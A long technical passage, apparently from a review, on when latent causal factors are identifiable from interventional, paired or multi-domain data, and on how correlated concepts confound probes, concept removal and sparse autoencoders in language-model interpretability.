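With linear mixing, the shift is still informative. Let m1 and m2 be the changes in the picture when G1 (foot length) and G2 (height) each increase by one unit. Adding 3 to G1 moves the average picture by 3·m1, which reveals m1. The readouts whose mean does not move are the multiples of G2. Shifting height in another batch reveals m2, and m1 and m2 together determine both factors. This method assumes that each shift changed only one factor. If a growth treatment added 3 to both, the mean of G1 − G2 would not move, and the method would misidentify G1 − G2 as height.

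This argument fails when the mixing is nonlinear. Let R be the mixture G1 − 0.5·G2, which is independent of G2. The shift moves the mean of R from 0 to 3. Both means are equally far from 1.5, so (R − 1.5)² has the same distribution before and after the shift. The distribution of G2 + (R − 1.5)² is therefore also unchanged, even though this variable depends on foot length, so an unchanged distribution is no longer enough to identify height.

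Nonlinear readouts also weaken the argument for fixed factors. The variable (G1 − 2)·exp(G2) is 0 in every picture with G1 = 2, but it mixes the two factors in all other pictures. One can exclude such variables by restricting the decoder, or by fixing foot length at many different values.

### What fixed and randomised factors identify

Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, prove theorems for both remedies. Their first result needs no intervention. It assumes that the possible factor values fill some region of the factor space, and that the true decoder is a polynomial of finite degree whose coefficient matrix has full column rank. The learned decoder must be a polynomial of the same degree, the encoder's outputs must also fill some region, and the reconstruction must be perfect. Under these conditions, the latent variables Z are an affine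 function of the factors G, Z = A·G + c.

The case of one factor and degree 2 shows why. The learned decoder uses Z and Z², and it produces the same picture as the true decoder, so Z and Z² must both be polynomials of degree at most 2 in G. If Z had degree 2, Z² would have degree 4, so Z must be a linear function of G. The rank condition requires at least as many pixels as the polynomial has terms: 6 for two factors and degree 2, and 286 for ten factors and degree 3.

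Ahuja and colleagues then add data in which someone has fixed one factor, and they require one latent variable to be constant in those data. The calculation with constant readouts applies again, so this latent variable must be a shifted and rescaled copy of the fixed factor, provided the other factors still fill a region. One such dataset per factor identifies all the factors.

The theorem assumes nothing about how the factors depend on one another, because its proof uses only which values are possible, not how often they occur. A readout that includes a second factor changes whenever that factor does, however strongly the factor is correlated with others. The factors may share a hidden cause, influence one another or form a feedback loop. The theorem also covers data selected for a fixed factor value rather than produced by an intervention, such as pictures with the same background colour.

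However, selection can break the condition on the other factors. In the printer's catalogue, all the blue objects are cubes, so selecting them fixes shape as well as colour, and constancy cannot distinguish the two. Painting every object blue instead would leave both rings and cubes. The theorem concerns continuous factors, but the same problem arises if fixing one by selection leaves another with only one possible value.

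An experimenter can often randomise a factor but not hold it constant. A perfect intervention removes all influence of the factor's causes, while an imperfect one leaves some. For both kinds, Ahuja and colleagues use the support, which is the set of values the factors can take. They assume that all ranges are bounded and that, after the intervention, the range of the changed factor does not depend on the values of certain other factors.

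Suppose C, N1 and N2 in the two-factor example are uniform between −1 and 1 instead of normal, so that the factors have bounds. Both factors then range from −2 to 2, but they never differ by more than 2, so very short people never have long feet. Every combination becomes possible if the studio replaces everyone's foot length with a random number between −2 and 2, or if it does this for only one person in ten. The second intervention is imperfect, since C still influences the foot length of the other nine, and it lowers the correlation only from 0.50 to 0.43, but it still meets the condition. Adding a constant to everyone's foot length does not, because it only changes which combinations are missing.

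The theorem's guarantee depends on how many other factors the condition covers. Suppose there are ten factors. If the range of the changed factor is independent of all the others, one latent variable contains a single factor, and the other nine may mix the remaining nine factors. If its range is independent of only six others, one latent variable may mix up to four factors, and six other latent variables contain none of the factors mixed in that one. When there are only two factors, a single intervention separates them.

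No intervention is needed if the passive data already have factorized support. Ahuja and colleagues prove that bounded factors can then be identified up to order, shift and scale, because a polynomial decoder rules out curved mixtures such as the swirl.

### How well this works in simulations

In their first experiments, Ahuja and colleagues computed 200 measurements from six or ten factors, using random polynomials of degree 2 or 3. The factors were either independent or causally related. Training on reconstruction alone gave an MCC between 60 and 80 out of 100. Requiring one latent variable to be constant in each interventional dataset raised it to between 95 and 100. Correlated factors can inflate the MCC, but the lower scores from reconstruction alone suggest that correlation does not explain the high scores here. With ten factors and degree 3, 200 measurements were too few to satisfy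 the rank condition, but the MCC was still at least 97, so the condition seems stricter than necessary.

They also trained an image network on drawings of two balls, with the balls' four coordinates as the factors. The decoder in this case is not a polynomial, so the theory requires many fixed values per factor and guarantees only approximate recovery. The table gives the MCC out of 100.

| Fixed values per factor | Independent factors | Linear causal links | Nonlinear causal links |
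|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 43 | 35 |
| 3 | 72 | 74 | 65 |
| 5 | 88 | 84 | 77 |
| 7 | 88 | 86 | 82 |
| 9 | 88 | 85 | 81 |

Scores are low with one value, as expected from the example (G1 − 2)·exp(G2). They stop rising after five to seven values, so something other than the number of datasets limits them. None of these simulations included a hidden common cause, although the theorems allow one.

### Pairs of pictures

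A pair of pictures that share some factors is more informative than two separate datasets. Suppose the studio photographs a person, changes only their foot length and photographs them again. C, N1 and N2 stay the same, so height is the same in both pictures. A readout that never changes within such pairs satisfies φ(g1, g2) = φ(g1′, g2) for all foot lengths g1 and g1′, so it depends on height alone. This argument works for nonlinear readouts and for any decoder that maps different factor values to different pictures. It does not depend on the distribution of the factors, so it does not depend on C.

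For their models trained on pairs, Träuble and colleagues used a method that a group led by Francesco Locatello proposed in 2020 for pictures that share all but a few factors. Such methods rely on strong assumptions about where the pairs come from.

First, the shared factors must be identical in both observations. Two photographs of a child taken a year apart do not qualify, because growth has changed both foot length and height. Second, the changes must vary enough from pair to pair. With three factors, it is enough if some pairs share only the first, others only the second and others only the third. If foot length and height always change together, no pair separates them. Third, someone has to create or find the pairs. Two different people with equally long feet would also form a suitable pair, but finding them requires measuring their feet.

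Causal links between factors complicate the method. If foot length causes height through G2 = G1/2 + M, adding 2 to someone's foot length also adds 1 to their height. Both factors change, but the readout M = G2 − 0.5·G1 stays the same, so a method that equates unchanged variables with factors would find this mixture. Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) address this case in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*. They prove that, under mild assumptions, pairs from before and after random, unknown interventions identify both the factors and their causal structure with no other labels. Their models recovered both from simple pictures, including simulated scenes of a robot moving objects.

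### Whether theorems on latent causal graphs allow a hidden common cause

Brehmer and colleagues' result belongs to a group of theorems about latent causal graphs, in which each latent variable is a function of its direct causes and its own noise term. As *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* explains, assuming that the noise terms are independent amounts to assuming that there are no unmeasured common causes. In the two-factor example, leaving the common cause C out of the graph would make the noise terms C + N1 and C + N2, which have a correlation of 0.5.

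Adding C to the graph as a third latent variable does not help either, because these theorems usually assume that the latent variables can be computed from the picture. C cannot be, since it still has variance 1/3 when both factors are known.

When the variables are observed, one can avoid confounding by intervening on each of them. *Computationally and statistically efficient learning of causal Bayes nets using path queries* (2017) notes that this removes any association due to hidden confounders, so any remaining association shows a causal effect. A learner that has only images must first find the variables.

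Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, explicitly require independent noise terms. They don't assume a particular form for the causal functions or the decoder, but the decoder must be smooth and invertible. For two factors, they need passive data, one perfect intervention on each factor, and a condition that rules out finely tuned coincidences. For any number of factors, they need two different perfect interventions on each, and the learner must know which pairs of datasets come from interventions on the same factor.

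A calculation with densities suggests that a hidden common cause affects these two theorems differently. Suppose the studio draws foot length at random, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in one dataset, and with mean 1 and variance 1 in another. Height has the same distribution in both. The ratio between the probabilities of the same picture in the second and first datasets is

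exp(G1 − 0.5),

whatever the decoder and the distribution of C. An ideal classifier trained to distinguish the two datasets would therefore use foot length alone. Von Kügelgen and colleagues' proof for any number of factors uses such ratios to separate the factors. This step requires only that the rest of the process be the same in both datasets, so it also works when the factors share a hidden cause. Their next step, which recovers the arrows, does rely on independent noise terms.

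The theorem for two factors uses the ratio of the distributions in an interventional dataset and a passive one. If foot length and height share no hidden cause, the distribution of height given foot length is the same in both datasets and cancels from the ratio. If they do share one, height depends on foot length in one dataset but not in the other, so the ratio contains both factors and the proof fails. This hidden cause should be detectable from the true factors, because an unconfounded graph cannot produce a correlation that disappears when either factor is randomised.

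The same calculation shows why imperfect interventions are harder to use. When the studio adds 3 to everyone's foot length, the ratio to the passive data is exp(2·G1 − G2 − 3), which depends on both G1 and G2. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that imperfect interventions are generally not enough for full recovery, even in linear models.

In their experiments, they simulated two factors, one of which caused the other, and fitted models with correct and incorrect graphs and intervention targets. In most of the 50 simulated processes, the correct model had the highest likelihood on new data, and only the correct models came close to recovering the factors. The simulations contained no hidden common cause.

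Other theorems in this group relax different assumptions. Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues (2023), in *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning*, also use two perfect interventions per factor, but the learner need not know which datasets come from interventions on the same factor. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, assume linear causal effects and linear mixing. They prove that one intervention per latent variable is then enough to identify the model, and that if any variable lacks an intervention, different models can fit the data equally well.

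*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) allows environments to differ through imperfect interventions on several unknown factors at once. It assumes that each factor is a smooth function of its causes plus normally distributed noise, and that the environments differ in enough ways. Even two causally linked factors require at least eight environments.

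Their method first finds which pairs of factors are dependent given all the others. It then looks for a factor that causes no others and treats the factors paired with it as its causes. Foot length and height would be dependent because of their hidden common cause C, so the method would draw an arrow between them. Even without a hidden common cause, the method is not guaranteed to separate the factors fully. If foot length causes height, the method recovers the arrow, but the latent variable for height may still be a mixture of height and foot length.

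### Domains that rescale the factors

Two papers from 2026 allow hidden common causes and require no intervention on a chosen factor, but they assume linear models. They use data from several domains, such as laboratories or groups of people. *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (Xu, Parkkonen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the joint distribution of the factors differs between domains only in the scale of each factor. Its example is brain scanning, where the strength of activity in each region differs between people while the dependence between regions stays similar.

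In the two-factor example, suppose a second domain doubles G1. The correlation between foot length and height is 0.5 in both domains. The sum and difference of the factors have a correlation of 0 in the first domain but 0.65 in the second. One can therefore look for latent variables whose correlations are the same in every domain. Two domains are too few, because their covariances provide six numbers for seven unknowns.

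Xu, Parkkonen and colleagues prove that the factors are identifiable up to order, scale and sign if there are enough sufficiently different domains. Five such domains guarantee this for two factors, and 715 for ten. They stress that these are worst-case numbers and that far fewer domains are often enough in practice. Unlike the methods that condition on an auxiliary variable, theirs does not require the factors to be independent within each domain, but their dependence has to be the same in every domain. If C varied more in one domain, for instance because the people there differed more in age, the correlation between foot length and height would be higher there and the assumption would fail.

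*Causal Discovery for Linear Models with Latent Confounding via Multi-domain Identifiable Representation Learning* (Xu, Hyvärinen and Magliacane, 2026) applies this idea to variables that are already measured. Its three-step method, LinADMG, is meant to distinguish direct effects from hidden common causes, which is impossible with a single dataset of normally distributed variables.

1. Treat the measured variables as linear mixtures of noise terms, which may be dependent, and recover these terms from the differences between domains.
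2. Use the assumption that there are no causal loops to match each noise term to its variable and calculate the direct effects.
3. Test the noise terms for dependence. Two dependent terms indicate a hidden common cause.

When foot length and height are measured, a domain that doubles the noise term of foot length distinguishes the two explanations. If C is the common cause, the noise terms are the factors themselves, and their correlation stays at 0.5. If foot length causes height, the greater variation in foot length carries over to height, and the correlation between the two rises to 0.76. The third step can miss a common cause if its effects cancel. For example, one noise term might contain the sum of two hidden causes of equal variance and the other their difference, and with normal variables the two terms would then be independent.

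The simulation had ten measured variables and ten hidden ones, with normal noise and 5,000 observations in each domain. Links among the hidden variables made the noise terms dependent. The experiment compared the version of LinADMG for rescaled domains with LiNGAM, an older method that assumes independent, non-normal noise terms. The table gives the mean F1 score and its standard deviation over 20 runs. F1 is 1 if a method finds all the true links and no false ones.

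| Links among hidden variables | LinADMG, direct effects | LiNGAM, direct effects | LinADMG, confounded pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 ± 0.06 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | none exist |
| 5 | 0.88 ± 0.20 | 0.82 ± 0.10 | 0.78 ± 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.80 ± 0.28 | 0.67 ± 0.10 | 0.82 ± 0.13 |

LinADMG's score for direct effects falls more slowly than LiNGAM's as confounding grows, but its results vary much more from run to run. If we treat the runs as independent, its lead is about 1.4 standard errors with five hidden links and two with ten. The slightly higher score for confounded pairs in the last row may partly reflect the larger number of such pairs. Without any confounding, LiNGAM is better, and LinADMG wrongly classifies almost seven of the 45 possible pairs as confounded. More domains help considerably; with five hidden links, tripling their number raised the score for direct effects from 0.88 to 0.98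 and the score for confounded pairs from 0.78 to 0.93.

Results on a simulated factory line were much worse. Two versions of LinADMG scored below 0.1 for direct effects when the relations between variables were nonlinear, as in the original simulator. The better version reached 0.51 when linear relations replaced the nonlinear ones.

The table compares the conditions of the main results. "Not covered" means that the theorem's causal model contains no hidden common cause.

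| Source | Data | Type of change | Hidden common cause | What one recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and colleagues | Passive data and one dataset per factor; polynomial decoder | One factor fixed | Allowed | Each factor |
| Ahuja and colleagues | The same, with bounded factors | Perfect, or imperfect with an independent range | Allowed | Groups of factors, sometimes single ones |
| Brehmer and colleagues | Pairs from before and after a change | Unknown interventions | Not covered | Factors and graph |
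| Squires and colleagues | One intervention per factor; linear model and mixing | Perfect for full recovery | Not covered | Factors and graph |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | Two datasets per factor, with known pairing | Perfect | Not covered | Factors and graph |
| Varıcı and colleagues | Two datasets per factor, with unknown pairing | Perfect | Not covered | Factors and graph |
| Ng and colleagues | Many environments | Perfect or imperfect, several factors at once | Not covered | Graph; some factors stay mixed |
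| Xu, Parkkonen and colleagues | Many domains; linear mixing | Each factor rescaled | Allowed | Each factor |
| Xu, Hyvärinen and Magliacane | Many domains; measured variables and linear effects | Noise terms rescaled, or other suitable changes | Allowed | Direct effects and confounded pairs |

### Where such data exist

Robotics comes closest to the studio in the example. A robot can easily produce pairs by moving one joint, holding the others still and taking a picture before and after. But it may not control everything it changes. An arm that pushes one object into another moves both, and Ng and colleagues mention robotics as a field where the targets of interventions are often unknown.

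Biologists can switch genes on or off in large numbers of cells, and Squires and colleagues demonstrate their method on measurements of gene activity in single cells. Common techniques, such as RNA interference, which Ng and colleagues give as an example, often change a gene's activity without removing the influence of other genes on it. Such imperfect interventions are more like adding 3 to everyone's foot length than setting it to 2. One gene also may not correspond to one latent factor. If the factors are broader processes in the cell, changing a single gene may alter several of them.

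The required experiments are usually impossible for sensitive attributes of people, such as age, sex or ethnic origin. Nobody can change a person's age and leave the rest of their life unchanged. Editing a photograph changes the person's apparent age rather than their actual age, and an editing program trained on correlated data may also change other features. Pairs of photographs that differ only in the person's age are no easier to obtain, because other things about the person also change over the years.

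Researchers can still select data by an attribute if it is recorded. For example, age is constant in a dataset of photographs of 40-year-olds, so Ahuja and colleagues' theorem applies if the decoder is a polynomial and the other factors still vary freely. This could help to find a latent variable for age, but it would not show how a person's other features would differ if they were older. The theorem does not cover attributes with only two recorded values, because it requires factors that vary continuously.

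## Confounded concepts in the interpretation of trained networks

The methods described so far shape a representation during training, but people who study large language models usually start with a network that is already trained. The network processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers search these activations for concepts such as whether a sentence is in the past tense or whether a statement is true.

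Concepts are the generative factors of text, and they are seldom independent because genre, author and subject influence many of them at once. An interpretability tool fitted to ordinary text can therefore detect one concept in place of another, even if the network represents the two separately.

### Probes

A linear probe is a regression or classifier that predicts a concept from the activations. Suppose a network stores foot length (G1) and nothing else. If foot length and height (G2) have a correlation of 0.5, a probe trained to predict height will learn to output 0.5·G1, with an R² of 0.25. At a correlation of 0.95, its R² would be 0.90. The probe's success shows that the activations contain information about height, but not that the network represents height.

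Researchers often check probes with a control task. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that they give each word a random label and test whether the probe can learn these labels too. If it can, it may simply be memorising words. The control task doesn't detect confounding, because a probe can predict one concept from another that correlates with it, such as height from foot length, without memorising anything.

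Testing the probe on data without the correlation does detect it. If foot length and height are independent in the test data, the output 0.5·G1 has a mean squared error of 2.5, compared with 2 for always guessing the average, so the R² falls from 0.25 to −0.25. If the network had stored height separately, the R² would have stayed at 1.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes for truth that did poorly on negated statements, even after training on the same statements without the negation and on other negated statements. Negation reverses whether a statement is true but leaves most of its words unchanged. The probes were therefore probably detecting something that usually accompanies truth rather than truth itself.

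In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They controlled the correlation between positive sentiment and science in the training data by repeating sentences that had both. They tested probes on activations from two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The probes' MCC stayed constant up to a training correlation of about 0.5 and fell beyond that.

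This is better than the foot-length example would suggest, presumably because both models store the two concepts separately. When a concept is clearly present in the activations, relying on a correlated one does little to improve a probe's accuracy. But researchers usually use probes to find out whether a concept is present at all, so they cannot assume that it is when they interpret the result. *Probing the Probes* (2025) warns that people who have chosen a target concept in advance may be too confident that their probe has found it. It also says that, to its authors' knowledge, no one had previously studied extensively how to detect and reduce such spurious correlations in probes.

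### Removing a concept

A network may also store a concept without using it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the network's output. Elazar and colleagues proposed a test for this. They used a probe to find the directions in which a property can be read from the activations, removed those directions, and measured how much the model's performance changed.

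Correlation makes this test hard to interpret too. Suppose a network stores foot length and height in two separate coordinates, and its output depends only on height. There are several ways to remove foot length.

| Procedure | What remains | R² of a new probe for G1 | Variance of the height part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | G1 and G2 | 1 | 2 |
| Delete the foot length coordinate | G2 | 0.25 | 2 |
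| Remove all linear information about G1 | G2 − 0.5·G1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Delete directions until every probe fails | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

Deleting the coordinate leaves the output unchanged, which correctly shows that the network did not use foot length. But a new probe can still predict foot length from height, so someone might conclude that the removal had failed. Removing all linear information about foot length prevents this prediction, but it does so by changing height as well. The output then changes by a mean square of 0.5, a quarter of its variance, so the network appears to use foot length. The last procedure deletes height entirely, because height is the next best predictor of foot length.

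A loss of performance after concept removal may therefore be due to a correlated concept. Removing all linear information still suits the employer in the earlier fairness example, who wanted to remove a correlation rather than find out what a network uses.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) works with parts of the network rather than removing concepts. For toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, it traces which internal nodes influence a probe's score and which influence the model's output. Switching off nodes that mattered only to the probe collapsed its signal but almost never changed the model's behaviour. Switching off nodes that mattered only to the output changed the generated text in every case, with a negligible effect on the probe. These results partly follow from how the two groups were chosen, but they show that both kinds of node exist.

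### Sparse autoencoders

A probe needs labels for a concept someone has thought of in advance, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for concepts without labels. SAEs rely on the hypothesis that a network represents each concept, or feature, as a direction, and that the activations for a token are the sum of the directions of the features present. There may be more features than activations, in which case their directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition.

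An SAE approximates the activations x by

x̂ = b + a1·d1 + a2·d2 + …,

where b is a constant, d_i is the direction of latent variable i, and a_i is the strength with which it fires, which is never negative. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(a1 + a2 + …).

The second term is the sparsity penalty, which pushes the SAE to represent each token with few latent variables. Some versions have no penalty and instead keep only the strongest latent variables. L0 is the average number of latent variables active per token.

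Unlike a VAE, an SAE has no prior that makes its latent variables independent. Träuble and colleagues' proposition therefore does not apply to it, and it need not mix correlated features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, confirmed this in a small simulation. With two correlated features and two latent variables, the SAE recovered both features exactly. But when it had only one latent variable, it mixed them, an effect the researchers call feature hedging.

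Suppose feature f1 marks text about cooking and f2 marks measurements, and their directions are at right angles. The SAE has one latent variable, which fires with strength 1 whenever the text is about cooking.

1. When the latent variable is silent, only b remains. The best value for b is the average activations of other text, which is P(f2 | not f1)·f2.
2. When it fires, the best reconstruction is the average for cooking text, f1 + P(f2 | f1)·f2.
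3. Its direction has to supply the difference, f1 + [P(f2 | f1) − P(f2 | not f1)]·f2.

The expression in brackets is the slope of a regression of f2 on f1. In the two-factor example, this slope is 0.5, so a latent variable that follows foot length would add half a unit of height for every unit of foot length. The table shows the result for the probabilities in the simulations.

| Relation between the features | f2 present when f1 is | f2 present when f1 is not | Direction of the latent variable |
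|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | f1 |
| f2 occurs only with f1 | 20% | 0% | f1 + 0.2·f2 |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | f1 + 0.1·f2 |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | f1 − 0.1·f2 |

The trained SAEs showed all four patterns. In the second case, the share of f2 was about a quarter instead of a fifth because the encoder also picked up f2, which made the latent variable fire more strongly when f2 was present. A stronger sparsity penalty prevented the mixing only for the positive correlation. In that case, a latent variable that responds to f2 also fires for f2 alone, which the penalty discourages. In the other two cases, the mixture doesn't make the latent variable fire more often.

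Hedging thus needs both correlated features and too few latent variables. The correlation determines which features get mixed, and the shortage of latent variables means that mixing them lowers the reconstruction error. Both conditions are likely to hold for language models, since even very large SAEs seem to miss some features.

The true features of a real network are unknown, so Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso measured hedging indirectly. They trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, added 64 latent variables and trained it on another 250 million. If an old latent variable had included part of a feature that a new one now represented, it should lose that part. They therefore measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones, compared with random directions and with an SAE that received the same extra training but no new latent variables. For Gemma-2-2B, hedging was far greater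 in SAEs with 4,096 latent variables or fewer, but was still present at 65,536. In one case they added a single latent variable, which came to represent style sheets in web pages. The old latent variable that changed most represented an HTML attribute used mainly to link to style sheets.

### Too few active latent variables

An SAE with enough latent variables can still mix features if too few latent variables can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) simulated five features, with an average of two present at a time. One feature was correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2, meaning that two latent variables were active on average, learned all five features correctly. They then started another SAE from the correct solution and reduced its L0 to 1.8. During training, the latent variables for the four features each took on a component of the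 fifth. This component was negative when the correlations were negative.

In a larger simulation with 50 features, 11 were present on average, but the SAE could use only five latent variables per token. Its mean squared error was 4.88 with the true directions and 2.73 with the mixed directions it learned. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is below the true value, the correct solution is not a local minimum of the expected error, so training moves away from it.

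Plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the lower curve is a common but unreliable way to compare SAEs, because a perfect SAE would lose this comparison below the true L0. An L0 that is too high also causes mixing but leaves many latent variables correct, whereas one that is too low affects all of them.

One proposed way to choose L0 is to calculate the average absolute cosine similarity between the directions of different latent variables. Mixing the same features into many latent variables makes their directions more alike, and in simulations this measure was lowest at the true L0. For SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and probes restricted to a few latent variables worked best near the same point. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100. However, the curve is sometimes nearly flat over a wide range, so the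 measure is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best one. It also doesn't directly test whether the latent variables match the network's features.

### Feature absorption

The sparsity penalty causes a different problem when one feature implies another. For example, any token that is the word "short" also starts with S. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (*A is for Absorption*, 2024) show that an SAE can then activate fewer latent variables by letting the one for "short" also represent the initial S. They call this "feature absorption".

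Let f1 be "starts with S" and f2 be "short". The correct solution has one latent variable for each. Their alternative depends on a number δ between 0 and 1:

- The first latent variable fires with strength f1 − δ·f2, and its direction is f1.
- The second fires with strength f2, and its direction is f2 + δ·f1.

Here f1 and f2 in the strengths are 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not. For a word such as "sun", the first latent variable fires with strength 1 and the second is silent. For "short", they fire with strengths 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

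(1 − δ)·f1 + f2 + δ·f1 = f1 + f2.

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, so the loss varies with δ only through the sparsity penalty. If 20 percent of tokens have f1 alone and 5 percent have both features, the average activity is 0.20 + 0.05·(2 − δ). It falls from 0.30 without absorption (δ = 0) to 0.25 at δ = 1, where the latent variable for "starts with S" no longer fires for "short".

The calculation allows directions of any length. Many SAEs fix the length at 1, so the second latent variable would have to fire with strength √2 to produce f1 + f2. The average activity would then be 0.27, still below 0.30.

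Perfect reconstruction is possible here because "short" never occurs without its initial S, so the two features lack factorized support. If they were independent, the second latent variable would wrongly add an S to words that have f2 alone. The effect can still occur when f2 sometimes appears without f1. In a simulation where f2 occurred with f1 95 percent of the time, the latent variable for f1 fired with strength 1 when f1 was alone and 0.67 when both were present.

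Absorption therefore results mainly from sparsity combined with an extreme form of dependence. It does not require a common cause, since the link between "short" and S comes from spelling. An SAE that fixes the number of active latent variables instead of using a sparsity penalty has the same problem, because absorption frees a latent variable to represent something else.

In Gemma-2-2B, one latent variable seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire for "short". A latent variable for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction was about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" probe as the first variable's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Switching it off greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. After Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues removed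 the probe's direction from this latent variable, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more frequent in wider and sparser SAEs. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it requires the main latent variable to be completely inactive and a single other one to take over. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because after that the model has already moved the information to another token.

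| Problem | Relation between features | Main cause | Gets worse with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Any correlation | Too few latent variables | A narrower SAE |
| Mixing at low L0 | Any correlation | Too few active latent variables | A lower L0 |
| Absorption | One feature always or nearly always implies the other | Sparsity penalty or limit | A wider or sparser SAE |

Two other papers describe failures that do not depend on correlation. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that superposition alone generally prevents SAEs from recovering the true features. Features whose directions overlap with many others come out too weak or vanish. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) finds latent variables that have no causal effect in simulations that contain no hierarchy of features. These latent variables arise when a network represents two features as opposite directions.

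### Proposed remedies

Since narrow SAEs suffer from hedging and wide ones from absorption, changing the width exchanges one problem for the other. Matryoshka SAEs combine several widths by training nested groups of latent variables, such as the first 128, the first 512, and so on, to each reconstruct the activations without the remaining variables. If the latent variable for "starts with S" is in the first group and the one for "short" is not, the first group reconstructs the activations for "short" better when the "starts with S" variable fires there too, which discourages absorption.

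*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites tests on Gemma-2-2B in which this design substantially reduced absorption. But the first group is a narrow SAE, so it is prone to hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso noticed that hedging adds part of a specific feature to the encoder of the general one, while absorption subtracts it. They therefore gave the smaller groups less weight in the training loss, so that the two errors might cancel.

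In a simulation with one general feature and three equally frequent specific ones, a weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect results. When the specific features had probabilities of 0.02, 0.2 and 0.5, no single weight worked for all of them. On Gemma-2-2B, weighting each group about 0.75 times as much as the next larger one improved several scores over both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE.

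One test gave a different result, with better scores when the smaller groups had more weight. It starts with a classifier trained on data in which profession and gender always occur together, and checks whether switching off a few latent variables makes the classifier ignore the unwanted concept. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso say they do not fully understand why, since scores on a similar test were better with the lower weight. The result matters because, of the two tests, the first deals most directly with correlated concepts.

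Other remedies act on the latent variables' activity. *C²R* (2026) penalises redundant activity across different inputs, and criticises Matryoshka SAEs for their less accurate reconstruction. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) uses masking during training, which also reduces absorption but makes reconstruction somewhat less accurate. An SAE can improve its reconstruction by mixing correlated features, so a worse reconstruction isn't necessarily a fault.

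A more basic difficulty is that an SAE may learn a combination of features rather than each feature separately. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a latent variable for "red triangle" instead of separate ones for "red" and "triangle". The combination reconstructs a red triangle equally well with one active latent variable instead of two. The more often two features occur together, the more this reduces activity.

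The evidence for these problems comes from small models and simulations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists the paper on hedging as a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The paper on absorption appeared at NeurIPS in 2025, and the paper on L0 appeared at ICML in 2026.

### Changing one concept at a time

If an SAE has separated two concepts, making one of its latent variables fire more strongly (called steering) should change only one of the concepts in the network's output. Mueller and colleagues tested this with their labelled sentences and several kinds of SAE.

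The scores based on association looked good. Most latent variables contained information about only one concept, but each concept was spread over many latent variables, and probes generally needed about ten of them to reach full accuracy. Mueller and colleagues then took the latent variable most correlated with each concept, set it to five times its highest value in the training data, and used probes on the last layer to measure how all the concepts changed.

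They divided the change in the intended concept by the sum of the changes in the others. In the two-factor example, a latent variable for overall size would score 1, because it changes foot length and height equally. The three types of SAE in their main comparison had average scores between 0.25 and 0.84. The best latent variables scored higher, up to 1.29. The sum covers seven to nine values of the other concepts, so many small side effects can also produce a low score.

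Correlation in the training data does not seem to be the main reason for these side effects. Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered the average score from 0.84 to 0.53 in one case but raised it from 0.45 to 0.67 in another. The side effects may arise because the latent variables that detect a concept in the input are mostly not the ones that control it in the output, an explanation Mueller and colleagues take from earlier work. Setting a latent variable to five times its maximum also produces activations that the network has never encountered, which could cause further side effects.

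Steering two latent variables at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98. This additivity does not establish that the variables are independent mechanisms. With a linear decoder, the effects of changing the sum and difference of foot length and height also add up exactly, although each changes both factors.

### Concept bottleneck models

Some networks have labelled concepts built in. A concept bottleneck model first predicts the concepts from an observation and then predicts a label from the concepts alone. For example, a bird classifier might first estimate wing colour and beak shape, then use only these to predict the species. People can inspect the concepts behind a decision and correct them.

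Correlation between a concept and the label lets other information pass through the bottleneck. Suppose foot length (G1) is the only concept and height (G2) is the label. If the model learns the concept first, it predicts foot length perfectly and then estimates height as 0.5·G1, with an R² of 0.25. But suppose it learns both steps together and minimises

(c − G1)² + (G2 − w·c)²,

where c is its estimate of the concept and w is a weight. For a given w, the best estimate is c = (G1 + w·G2)/(1 + w²), and the average loss is then 2 − 2w/(1 + w²). This is lowest at w = 1, where c = (G1 + G2)/2.

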